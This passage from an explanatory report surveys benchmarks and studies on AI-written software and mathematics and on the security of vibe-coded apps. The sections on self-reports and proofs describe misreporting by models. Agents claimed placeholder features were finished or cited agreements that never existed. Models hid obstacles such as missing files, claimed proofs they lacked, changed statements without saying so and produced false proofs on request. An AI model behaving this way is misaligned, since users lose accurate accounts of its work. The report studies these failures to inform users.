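| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points on the harder version and the other three lost 19 or more. The harder version therefore separated the models more clearly than the older benchmark, from which a user might have thought that the choice of model hardly mattered.

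In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison. Cognition's figures also come from a company with a product to sell, in its case a coding agent. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

Failed changes count as zero and no change can earn more than 100%, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of attempts cleared every blocker. If the successful attempts earned 90% on average, about 55% succeeded. Many still failed, but they were held to a higher standard than these projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the official solution differs from the change the project had accepted, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle errors in those original changes.

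### Rebuilding Linux tools and feeding them nonsense

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compares finished programs by people and by models under the same conditions, which neither of the trials above does. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, chose ten standard Linux programs and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write new versions in C. They then fuzzed both sets, which means running them on random input to find failures. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked from the programs' published manuals and could not see the original code or run the programs. Some of that code was probably in the model's training data, though the researchers saw no noticeable similarities.

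Agents worked in five stages, in which they turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, planned the program, wrote it, compared it with the manual and searched it for security faults. A person directed the process and settled questions that the manual left open. The largest program, a text viewer called `less`, was nearly 20,000 lines long.

For the fuzzing, the researchers first fed the programs 4,280 purely random inputs, totalling about 12 gigabytes. They also used a tool called AFL++, which starts from valid inputs, alters them at random and keeps the alterations that reach new parts of the program. AFL++ could not run on the program `less`. The researchers traced each failure to its cause so they could count each bug once, no matter how many inputs triggered it.

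| Program | What it does | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | Prints files | None | None |
| dash | Runs typed commands | 2 crashes | None |
| dc | Calculates | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| grep | Searches text | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| less | Shows text a screen at a time | 3 crashes | None |
| make | Builds programs from their source code | 1 crash | None |
| ptx | Makes an index of words in context | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
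| strings | Finds readable text in other files | None | None |
| tac | Prints a file's lines in reverse order | 1 crash, 1 hang | None |
| tnftp | Transfers files | 7 crashes | 1 crash |

In total, the human versions had 19 failures and the AI versions had 5. Many of the human versions' crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, an old weakness of C programs. For example, the human-written version of `less` could read one place past the end of a table that the AI version didn't have.

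Hangs made up 3 of the AI code's 5 failures and 4 of the human code's 19, so the AI code was more likely to hang, as Shafique and colleagues describe it, only as a share of its failures. Most of the AI versions' failures also had causes shared with the human versions. Both crashes and the hang in grep came from older libraries that the human versions also use. Both versions of dc hung because a few random characters can make the program try to calculate a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

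In the remaining program, ptx, the AI version built its index so inefficiently that it took over ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks. The researchers had told the agents to avoid needlessly slow methods. A non-expert could easily miss this kind of fault, because an inefficient method may still run quickly on a small test file.

A program can also do better in fuzz testing by failing to handle some input. The human-written version of tnftp crashed on some international characters. The AI version didn't, because it silently discards such characters when someone types them at its prompt. That is a bug for a user whose file names contain accented letters, but it doesn't count as a failure in a test that checks only for crashes and hangs.

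The researchers found much larger omissions while the agents were still building the programs. The agents' version of `less` had eleven options that the program accepted but ignored. Other agents missed these in four rounds of auditing. The program also passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, because some of the tests only checked that it accepted an option. The AI-written `make` passed all the tests that agents had written for it and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build real software with it, including the core of Linux and 17 other packages. Repairing it took about another week.

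A non-expert can copy part of this approach. Someone who asked for a bookkeeping program can run last year's accounts through it and compare the totals with the ones they already have. They could find a missing feature this way without reading any code, though they would not learn how to fix the program.

Shafique and colleagues insist that they were not vibe coding. They wrote detailed rules for the agents, and when the manual and available tests left the right behaviour unclear, the person in charge could run the original program to check. They conclude that agents can produce high-quality software efficiently "in the hands of an experienced programmer".

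They also expect directing agents to become less technical, and they tried a small maintenance task to see how that might work. An agent replaced the troublesome text-matching library in ptx with a safer one in about 15 minutes. It noticed that the new library could not support two of the program's options and asked the operator what to do. Asking is much safer than guessing, but the operator still has to know whether anyone needs those options.

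### Do models report their own failures?

A user who cannot inspect the work depends heavily on the agent's account of it. In the Wisconsin study, these accounts were often unreliable. Agents reported features as complete when they had written only a placeholder, and skipped others on the grounds that someone had agreed to leave them out, when nobody had. Shafique and colleagues recommend treating an agent's claims as hypotheses to check. Audits could also report faults that did not exist. One agent reported such a fault in grep, another changed the code to fix it, and the next audit had to undo the change.

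OpenAI has tested its newest models for omissions of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of their behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

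Suppose the marketer asks for total sales across four shops, and the file for one of them is missing. An agent could add up the other three, produce a neat chart and report that the job is done. The script would contain no error for a programmer to find, and the total would look plausible if the missing shop were small. The report would need a sentence telling the marketer that the fourth file was missing.

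OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can often recognise an obstacle and report it when told to. Users could similarly ask the agent to list everything it could not find, skipped or assumed. But an empty list would not prove that nothing had gone wrong, and it is unclear how well such a request works outside Codex. Users can also compare the report with what they supplied, for instance by asking for a separate total for each shop.

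Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers saw the new models declare tasks complete too early or get stuck in unproductive loops, despite impressive benchmark scores. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, but accepts that the experience of using the models could be better. The testers' reports are impressions rather than measured rates, so they don't show how common these problems are.

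### A vague request and nobody to review the result

In all these trials, people who understood software had largely settled what the program should do before the grading began. SWE-bench Verified supplies a description of the problem and an existing program. The Wisconsin agents had manuals, which ran to about 17 pages for grep alone. FrontierCode comes closest to ordinary use because its requests are short and leave things out, but the model can still use the project's existing code and written rules to work out much of what the maintainers would want. A person who asks for a budget app from scratch gives the model only a sentence or two.

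The results could be too pessimistic for someone who wants a small program for their own use. Maintainers have to look after a change for years and may reject it for untidiness that would hardly matter in such a program. Someone who plans to discard the program after a week can ignore many of the objections METR's maintainers raised.

These results could also be too optimistic for users who have no reviewer. A maintainer who rejects a faulty change sends it back to its author before it affects anyone else, but a user without a reviewer keeps the faulty version. The low failure counts from Wisconsin have the same limitation, because they describe programs that had been through many rounds of repair under experienced supervision. A lone user could have stopped much earlier, with a copy of make that built almost nothing and a report that every test had passed.

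To measure how well non-experts do with AI-written code, researchers would have to let them write requests in their own words and decide when the program was finished. An expert could then grade the programs they accepted, after asking each person what they had meant. An ordinary hidden test would not be enough, because its writers define the correct result before anyone has asked the user.

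## Graded trials of AI-written mathematics

Mathematics is easier to grade than software in one respect, because a clearly worded question has the same answer whoever asks it, whereas whether a budget app is right depends on what its owner wanted. Most mathematics benchmarks compare final answers with a key, which is quick and cheap but ignores how the model reached the answer. Experts can instead read the whole solution and decide whether each step follows from the ones before, as mathematicians do when they judge a proof.

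### How a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning

Mark some points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, placing the points so that no three lines cross at the same spot. The lines cut the disc into regions:

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |

Joining points on a circle with straight lines divides it into regions. Someone who has counted the regions for one to four points might assume that the number doubles with each added point. They would correctly answer 16 for five points but incorrectly answer 32 for six. Their five-point solution would get full marks if it were graded against an answer key, but an expert reading it would object that it doesn't justify the doubling. This doesn't affect a user who only needs the five-point answer, but a user who applies the method to more points will get a wrong result.

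*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on results from recent mathematics papers. One question concerned networks of one-way links in which each point has at most four links. Models had to find the smallest share of points that, if well chosen, can be removed to break every loop in any such network. The answer is 3/7, but about 90% of the attempts gave 2/5. A full solution needs an example of a network in which removing fewer than 3/7 of the points always leaves a loop, and a proof that no network requires removing more. The models that answered 3/7 had found a suitable network of seven points, but none gave a valid proof that 3/7 is always enough. Gemini 3 Pro cited a nonexistent paper to support its answer.

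### Research problems with a single answer

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath consists of original problems that would typically take a researcher in the field several hours to solve. The hardest are in Tier 4. In September 2026 OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. If OpenAI used the other 41, Astra solved 40.

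Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier 2026 model, on the old version of Tier 4. Not all of the rise since then is due to better models, because the old version had many faulty problems, and a model that solved one correctly could have lost the mark. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives its original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The revision a month later dealt with errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

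A nearly perfect score on Tier 4 does not mean the model can solve every problem in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean so that software could check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

### Forty-nine out of fifty

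*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. Physicists contributed problems from their own fields. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a specialist in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The problems extend known results by known methods, and none is a famous open question. The researchers adapted the problems to have numerical answers that an agent could not easily guess, and graded only those answers.

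Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without. In both cases it could write and run programs.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra with web search solved every problem but one, which no other agent solved either. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording was ambiguous.

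Fifty problems are a small sample, and with 50 others of the same kind Astra might have done a little better or worse. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, includes every rate p for which

|0.98 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 50)

The left side is the gap between p and the observed rate of 49/50. The right side is roughly the largest gap that chance would produce in 95% of samples of this size. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.895 or 0.996, so the interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. Astra's true failure rate on such problems could therefore be anywhere between one in a few hundred and one in ten.

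The interval accounts only for chance. It doesn't cover other kinds of questions, such as those a non-expert has worded vaguely. Chandra and colleagues also recruited many contributors they already knew, so the 50 problems are not a random sample of theoretical physics.

### When the answer key is wrong

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists had corrected the errors, Astra turned out to be right in all of these cases.

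The answer key in a graded trial is also calculated and can contain errors. A score therefore measures agreement with the key and understates a model's accuracy when the model is right and the key is wrong. If 4 of 50 answers in a key were wrong, a model that solved all 50 problems would score 46.

A mistake made by both a physicist and Astra would have been harder to find, because their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a particular reason to recheck them. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but not lower it. The students who programmed the missile-launch decision separately made some of the same mistakes, so shared errors are a real possibility here too.

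Non-experts face a similar problem when a chatbot contradicts a textbook. At least one of them is wrong, or they are answering different questions, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Astra's record in this trial is a reason to take its answer seriously, but the weaker agents' record is not. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, for example, took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space and used them unchanged in a four-dimensional problem. Chandra and colleagues say that some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert, but a non-expert would probably have seen only a precise number and a reference to a relevant paper.

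### How much depends on the model

Astra gave its 49 correct answers at its maximum effort setting, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex with up to eight hours for most problems. The runs cost less than $3 per problem on average. OpenAI's FrontierMath figure is the best score at any effort setting, and the company notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. OpenAI announced Astra for ChatGPT's paid plans, so someone with a free account may be using a weaker model that spends less time on each question.

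This may hardly matter on easier problems. On the university-level problems in the benchmark *Physics* (2025), GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2%, a gap of about two percentage points. On the research problems in TheoPhysEval, with web search, the gap between the same two models was 44 points. A user who compared them on coursework could easily conclude that they were equally good and trust the weaker one with much harder problems. Other models fall behind even on the coursework, where GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as Astra, scored 82.7% and Mistral Small 4 scored 63.8%.

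### Checking the steps in school and college algebra

Two studies from 2025 examined the working as well as the answers. They used models that are now old, but they show that the quality of the answers and the quality of the working can differ widely.

Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested five OpenAI models on college algebra: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Each model first solved 110 problems. On average 85.5% of the final answers were correct, with GPT-4 lowest at 74.5% and GPT-4o highest at 97.3%. The researchers then played the part of students and asked each model to tutor them through 30 problems without giving away the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 conversations:

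| What the reviewers assessed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 88.6% |
| Good tutoring | 90.0% |
| No errors anywhere | 56.6% |

The models did well on the rating for good tutoring, which covered clarity, feedback, encouragement and similar qualities that a student can judge. But in about a third of the conversations, the model made an error and still ended with the correct answer. Sometimes it rejected a correct answer from the student. Some errors were minor, such as treating √4 and 2 as different answers. The two reviewers didn't always agree on what counted as an error. For o1-preview, one found 22 conversations without errors and the other found 15.

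Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One task was to find two numbers from their sum and product. GPT-4o succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts and each of the others in all 30. Another was to find positive whole numbers that satisfy an equation such as 2x² = 3y³. On this task, o1 succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, DeepSeek-V3 in 21, DeepSeek-R1 in 20 and GPT-4o in 8.

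A user could check a proposed solution to the second task by substitution. For example, x = 18 and y = 6 make both sides of the equation equal 648. A reply that no solution exists can't be checked this way, and it would have been wrong for every equation in this study.

Zhang and Graf separated procedural errors, such as copying a number wrongly or mishandling a symbol, from conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding the problem. GPT-4o made both kinds on the equations, but they found no faulty step in the solutions where o1 got an equation wrong. The labels came from o1, and a person checked only a portion of them, so o1 may have overlooked its own mistakes.

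### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for leading high-school students that requires full proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times. Four experienced problem-solvers graded the attempts, and two of them marked each solution out of 7. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released before the problems became public, averaged 10.3, or about 25%. Seven of the eleven models scored 2 points or less.

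Many of these models did very well in contests that ask only for a number. In the olympiad their calculations were generally sound too, and the most common fault was flawed logic. Some solutions skipped a crucial step, calling it trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the graders could not find. Other solutions checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue, as in the doubling of the regions. QwQ made the opposite mistake when it correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem, then gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame a training method that rewards models for a single final answer in a box.

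Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 reported that it could not give a rigorous solution. A non-expert could therefore learn almost nothing from a model's claim to have proved something.

A year later the scores were much higher. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 earned 98.2% of the points on the 2026 olympiad. A panel of AI models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed all of them. The table compares these grades with the same models' scores on contests that count only the final answer:

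| Model | Final answers | Olympiad proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points behind on proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that six problems are too few to rank models reliably, and both models now have stronger successors. Still, a gap this large suggests that a high score on final answers is not enough to show that a model's reasoning is sound.

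### Questions that rest on a mistake

The questions in the trials so far were meant to have correct answers, but a non-expert may ask a chatbot to prove something false. Suppose a shop manager asks it to show that raising a price by 20% and then cutting it by 20% restores the original price. A price of $100 would rise to $120 and then fall to $96, so the claim is false, and a good chatbot would point that out. A chatbot that just follows the request will write an argument for the claim, and the manager, who already believes it, has little reason to look for the flaw.

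*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured how often models produce false proofs when asked to prove false statements. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements, which a former olympiad medallist checked. For example, a request to prove that an equation has a solution outside the ordinary number line became a request to prove that it has no such solution. Eleven models were told to prove 501 of these statements. GPT-5 accepted 28.5% of them and produced a false proof, the lowest rate of the eleven. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70.1%.

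Most models accepted false statements more often when the problem was too hard for them. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it couldn't. This is a concern for users who turn to a chatbot because a problem is difficult.

The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. It was largely following instructions, whether told to prove a statement or its opposite. Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check that a problem was correct before solving it cut its rate of false proofs by 34 percentage points, to about 36%. A user can do the same, or ask "Is this true?" instead of "Show that this is true". But models can still make mistakes when the wording is neutral. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked Gemini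 3.1 Pro in 2026 to decide whether research-level statements were true, it recognised 81% of the true ones but only 61% of the false ones.

### The newest models and false statements

MathArena's own test of this kind, BrokenArXiv, now uses statements that recent research papers have refuted. Models must try to prove them, with computing tools but no internet access. A reply earns 3 points if it identifies the statement as false, 2 if it discloses that it has no complete proof or has changed the statement, 1 if it changes the statement without disclosing this, and 0 if it claims to prove the statement as written. If the changed statement is still plainly false, the reply earns at most 1.

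Readers can easily miss that a model has changed the statement it was asked to prove. In an earlier version of the test, one claim was true in two dimensions and false in three. Most models proved the two-dimensional case and treated the rest as if it followed. A non-expert would have received a proof of a true statement that differed from the one they had asked about.

A model that always said it could not find a proof would score 66.7%. In the October 2026 edition, three of these five models did worse than that. The last column shows how well they did that month on questions with a single correct answer:

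| Model | False statements | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 49.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% | 83.0% |

These scores are shares of the available points, so 39.8% does not mean that Gemini 4 Argon claimed false proofs 60% of the time. To score that low, though, it must have earned 0 or 1 on at least 40% of its replies. It was much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro at finding answers but much worse at dealing with false statements, so a user can't infer one ability from the other.

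The best models have nearly stopped claiming to prove false statements. In the August edition, GPT-6 Astra did not do this in any of its 168 replies. It said that the statement was false in 77 of them and that it could not prove it in the other 91. It gave 13 wrong answers to that month's final-answer questions and presented each as a guess. In 2025, by contrast, almost every failed olympiad proof came with a claim of success.

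Caution alone would not make a model useful, since it could avoid false proofs by never claiming to prove anything. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1 Sol 53 true statements as well as the 53 corresponding false ones from the September edition, with two attempts at each:

| Reply | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits that the proof is incomplete | 34 | 49 |
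| Says that the statement is false | 2 | 55 |

The model claimed a proof 35 times as often for true statements as for false ones. If a user's statement has an even chance of being true, a claimed proof raises that chance to 70/72, or 97%. If only one in ten of the user's statements is true, a claimed proof raises the chance to about 80%. These figures give the chance that the statement is true, not that the proof is valid, because the trial did not check the 70 proofs. They also come from one model at its highest effort setting on research mathematics, and may not hold for a free chatbot or for a question like the shop manager's.

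All four replies in which the model misjudged whether a statement was true concerned the same question. The model had relied on a well-known 1996 theorem, to which the new paper had found a counterexample. It made the same mistake in both attempts at each version of the question, so asking a second time would not have exposed it.

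## Audits and case reports of software made by non-programmers

Researchers chose the tasks in the graded trials, but auditors examine apps that people have built and put online, often without anyone having read the code. They mostly look for security flaws, because an outsider can test whether an app leaks data but can't tell whether a budget total is what its owner wanted.

### How an app can work and still expose its data

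Suppose Ana puts her budget app online and Ben signs up too. The app keeps everyone's purchases in one database table:

| Owner | Purchase | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Groceries | $64 |
| Ana | Pharmacy | $38 |
| Ben | Rent | $900 |

When Ana opens the app, her browser downloads the page along with the database's address and a key. Every visitor gets the same key, which identifies the app rather than the person using it. The page uses the key to request the purchases whose owner is Ana, and the database returns two rows. When Ben opens the app, he sees only his rent.

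A stranger can copy the key from the page's source code and use it to request everyone's purchases from the database. If an access rule in the database releases each row only to its signed-in owner, the stranger gets nothing. If nobody has set a rule, the stranger gets all three rows.

Ana can't discover this by using the app. Her screen looks the same with or without the rule, because the page requests only her own purchases. Signing in with a second account wouldn't reveal the fault either. She would have to bypass the page, as the stranger did, or look up the rules in the database.

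KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, describes this weakness in apps made with Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions. Many of these apps store their data with Supabase, a database service. Lovable quickly scans for missing rules whenever someone publishes an app, but users must start the more thorough scan themselves, and Lovable says its scans cannot guarantee complete security. Supabase has tightened the default settings for new projects, but existing tables keep their old access settings.

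The two companies' customers may not know that they are responsible for any of this. According to a public vulnerability record from May 2025, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), strangers could read or change tables in sites made with Lovable. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Lovable disputes the record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

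### An audit of 200 live apps

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, June 2026) is an audit of apps written almost entirely by AI. To find them, the researchers searched GitHub, where developers store and share code, for traces of two tools. For example, Claude Code leaves a configuration folder, and Lovable names itself as the author in a page's hidden details. The search found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after the researchers removed very small and very large projects, tutorials and the like.

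The researchers then kept a project only if an AI had made its first recorded change, made at least 90% of all changes and written at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, typically about 8,000 lines long and built in about eight days. Of these, 984 were web apps that anyone could visit, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random. The criteria don't show who asked for the code, so some of the apps may be the work of professionals who let Claude Code write everything.

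Two AI agents each reviewed every app twice, using two different sets of security instructions. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 flaws. Merging the many duplicates and dropping any flaws that a person had introduced left 2,125. Another agent traced each of these through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined each remaining flaw and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

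The checks confirmed 1,186 flaws but rejected 44% of the merged candidates, so users who ask an AI for a security review should expect false alarms. Missed flaws seem to have been a smaller problem. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing the reports and found nothing the agents had missed.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw, and half of those had six or more. Deng and colleagues rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high in severity. Access-control flaws, which let people see or do things they shouldn't, affected 64% of the apps. Injection flaws, in which an app treats a visitor's text as instructions, affected 54%, and faulty identity checks affected 52%. The 91% is less informative than these figures because it would count an app whose only flaw was poor record-keeping.

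More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. Others came from temporary code that nobody had finished. In one live app, the sign-in code looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password. The code contained a note to add the check later. An owner who tested it with the right password would have got in and concluded that sign-in worked.

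### Does asking for security help?

To find out what might prevent such flaws, Deng and colleagues took 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature again, three times in each of eight set-ups, which gave 210 runs per set-up. The baseline was a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, given to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model. Each of the other set-ups changed one thing:

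| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 12% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 23% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 40% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 46% |

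Adding a request for production-ready code, which anyone can do, more than halved the rate at which the flaw returned. Detailed technical instructions increased the rate, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but still produced insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. The researchers looked only for the original flaw, so runs without it could still have contained others.

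A longer request can help if the extra text is about security. In August 2026, Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, compared six pairs of web apps. The two requests in each pair were identical except that one ended with a section of security requirements. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, produced all twelve apps. Andročec then examined them with automatic scanners and by hand:

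| App | Confirmed flaws without the section | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | 10 | 4 |
| Task manager | 6 | 2 |
| File upload | 8 | 5 |
| Shop | 7 | 3 |
| Contact form with link previews | 9 | 5 |
| Administrator's dashboard | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 24 |

All 13 flaws rated critical or high were in the apps made without the security section. The worst was in the task manager. After someone signs in, this app gives their browser a signed token, which it then accepts as proof of who they are. Normal sign-in would have worked, but the secret used for signing was written in the code, so anyone who learned it could make a token in another user's name and take over their account.

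Only manual testing confirmed that such a takeover was possible. The scanners didn't report it, and their most serious alert was a false alarm. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an app is safe. The comparison between the requests is tentative because Andročec used one model, generated each version once and classified the flaws alone. Chance may explain part of the difference.

In November, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built 100 apps with a paragraph of security requirements and 100 without. Almost all of the 400 apps ran (386), but automatic scanners reported at least three possible problems in every one. Adding the security requirements reduced the average from 20.1 to 13.5 possible problems per app, and the reduction was similar for both agents.

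But the security section also roughly doubled the number of ready-made packages the apps relied on. It named specific protections, such as password scrambling, and the agents often added sign-in components even to apps that had no users. High-severity warnings about the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54, while those about packages rose from 198 to 344. The smaller study had found no high-severity problems in the apps made with the security section, a result that Andročec now revises.

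The warnings about packages may overstate the danger, since an app might never use the faulty part of a package. Most of the additional warnings came from three packages, and 12 apps that used only safer equivalents had none of these. Naming the safer packages in the request might therefore help, but a non-expert would need someone to supply the names. Nobody checked any of the larger study's findings by hand.

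### Counts from firms that sell security checks

Some of the most alarming figures come from security firms, which gain customers when people worry about leaks. The Hamburg firm Crissy Field, which sells security checks, and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* studied 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase. KIberblick reports that 24,664 of them sent database entries to a visitor who had not signed in. This may be harmless, for example when the entries are a shop's product listings. Email addresses appeared in 7,403 projects, but the firm accepts that some were public contact addresses or test data, and that its sample does not represent all Lovable apps. It also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, which were probably not meant to be public.

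Estimates of how many databases are open also vary widely. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page for a scanning service, cites a count by another security firm, UpGuard, which checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases (roughly 5%) with tables that anyone could read. According to KIberblick, Christopher Helm had found almost half of the Supabase databases open in a check of 670 German websites in May. UpGuard requested only a table called "users" from each site, so it would have missed other open tables. Its sample also wasn't limited to AI-built sites, so the figure doesn't measure how safe those are.

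Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access counted 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with four tools. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company data. Replit and Base44, which make two of the tools, replied that a publicly accessible app isn't in itself evidence of a fault. Base44 added that the owners of two of the listed apps had deliberately made them public.

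Axios also checked several apps itself. One exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, and another exposed a British cabinet supplier's complete customer service conversations. Researchers told Axios that some tools made apps public unless users changed a setting. An app can therefore expose private data even if its code does what its owner asked.

### Rules for doors, windows and fires

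Faulty code in a smart home can cause physical harm. In June 2026, *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, by Andrao, Morra and Schiavo, reported a study of 14 adults with intellectual disabilities, who could gain independence from home automation. The participants watched videos of household situations and wrote or dictated instructions for handling them. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o 56 of these instructions, with a list of the home's devices and a floor plan, and had it write pseudo-code, a program outline that cannot be run.

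Two researchers judged that 37 of the outlines would work and that 19 contained errors. Six outlines involved safety risks. One participant wrote, "You have to warn if the house is on fire." The outline sent a warning, but it also unlocked doors, opened windows and turned on ceiling lights. Open windows can help fire and smoke spread, but a user who tried out the rule might think opening them was sensible.

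Another participant's rule was to wait while someone was in the bathroom. In ChatGPT's outline, the bathroom door would stay locked until a sensor detected movement inside, so someone who had collapsed could have been trapped. Andrao and colleagues warn that bad code could also disable a security alarm, although this did not happen in any of the six cases.

The results show how a model can fill a gap in a request with a dangerous action the user never mentioned. The model tested is now old, and the researchers told it to output only code, which ruled out questions about unclear rules, so a current assistant might make these mistakes at a different rate.

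### A cadet's prototype and a network open to anyone

Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet with no coding experience, spent three months building an app with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Lynch's mentor Laura Niss works, Lynch originally wanted an app that would recognise targets and manage communications on the battlefield. The chatbots often changed unrelated parts of the code, and Lynch spent much of the time learning to divide the work into small pieces and keep the chatbots on topic. Lynch ended up with a working prototype that instead analyses tactical maps and drafts planning documents.

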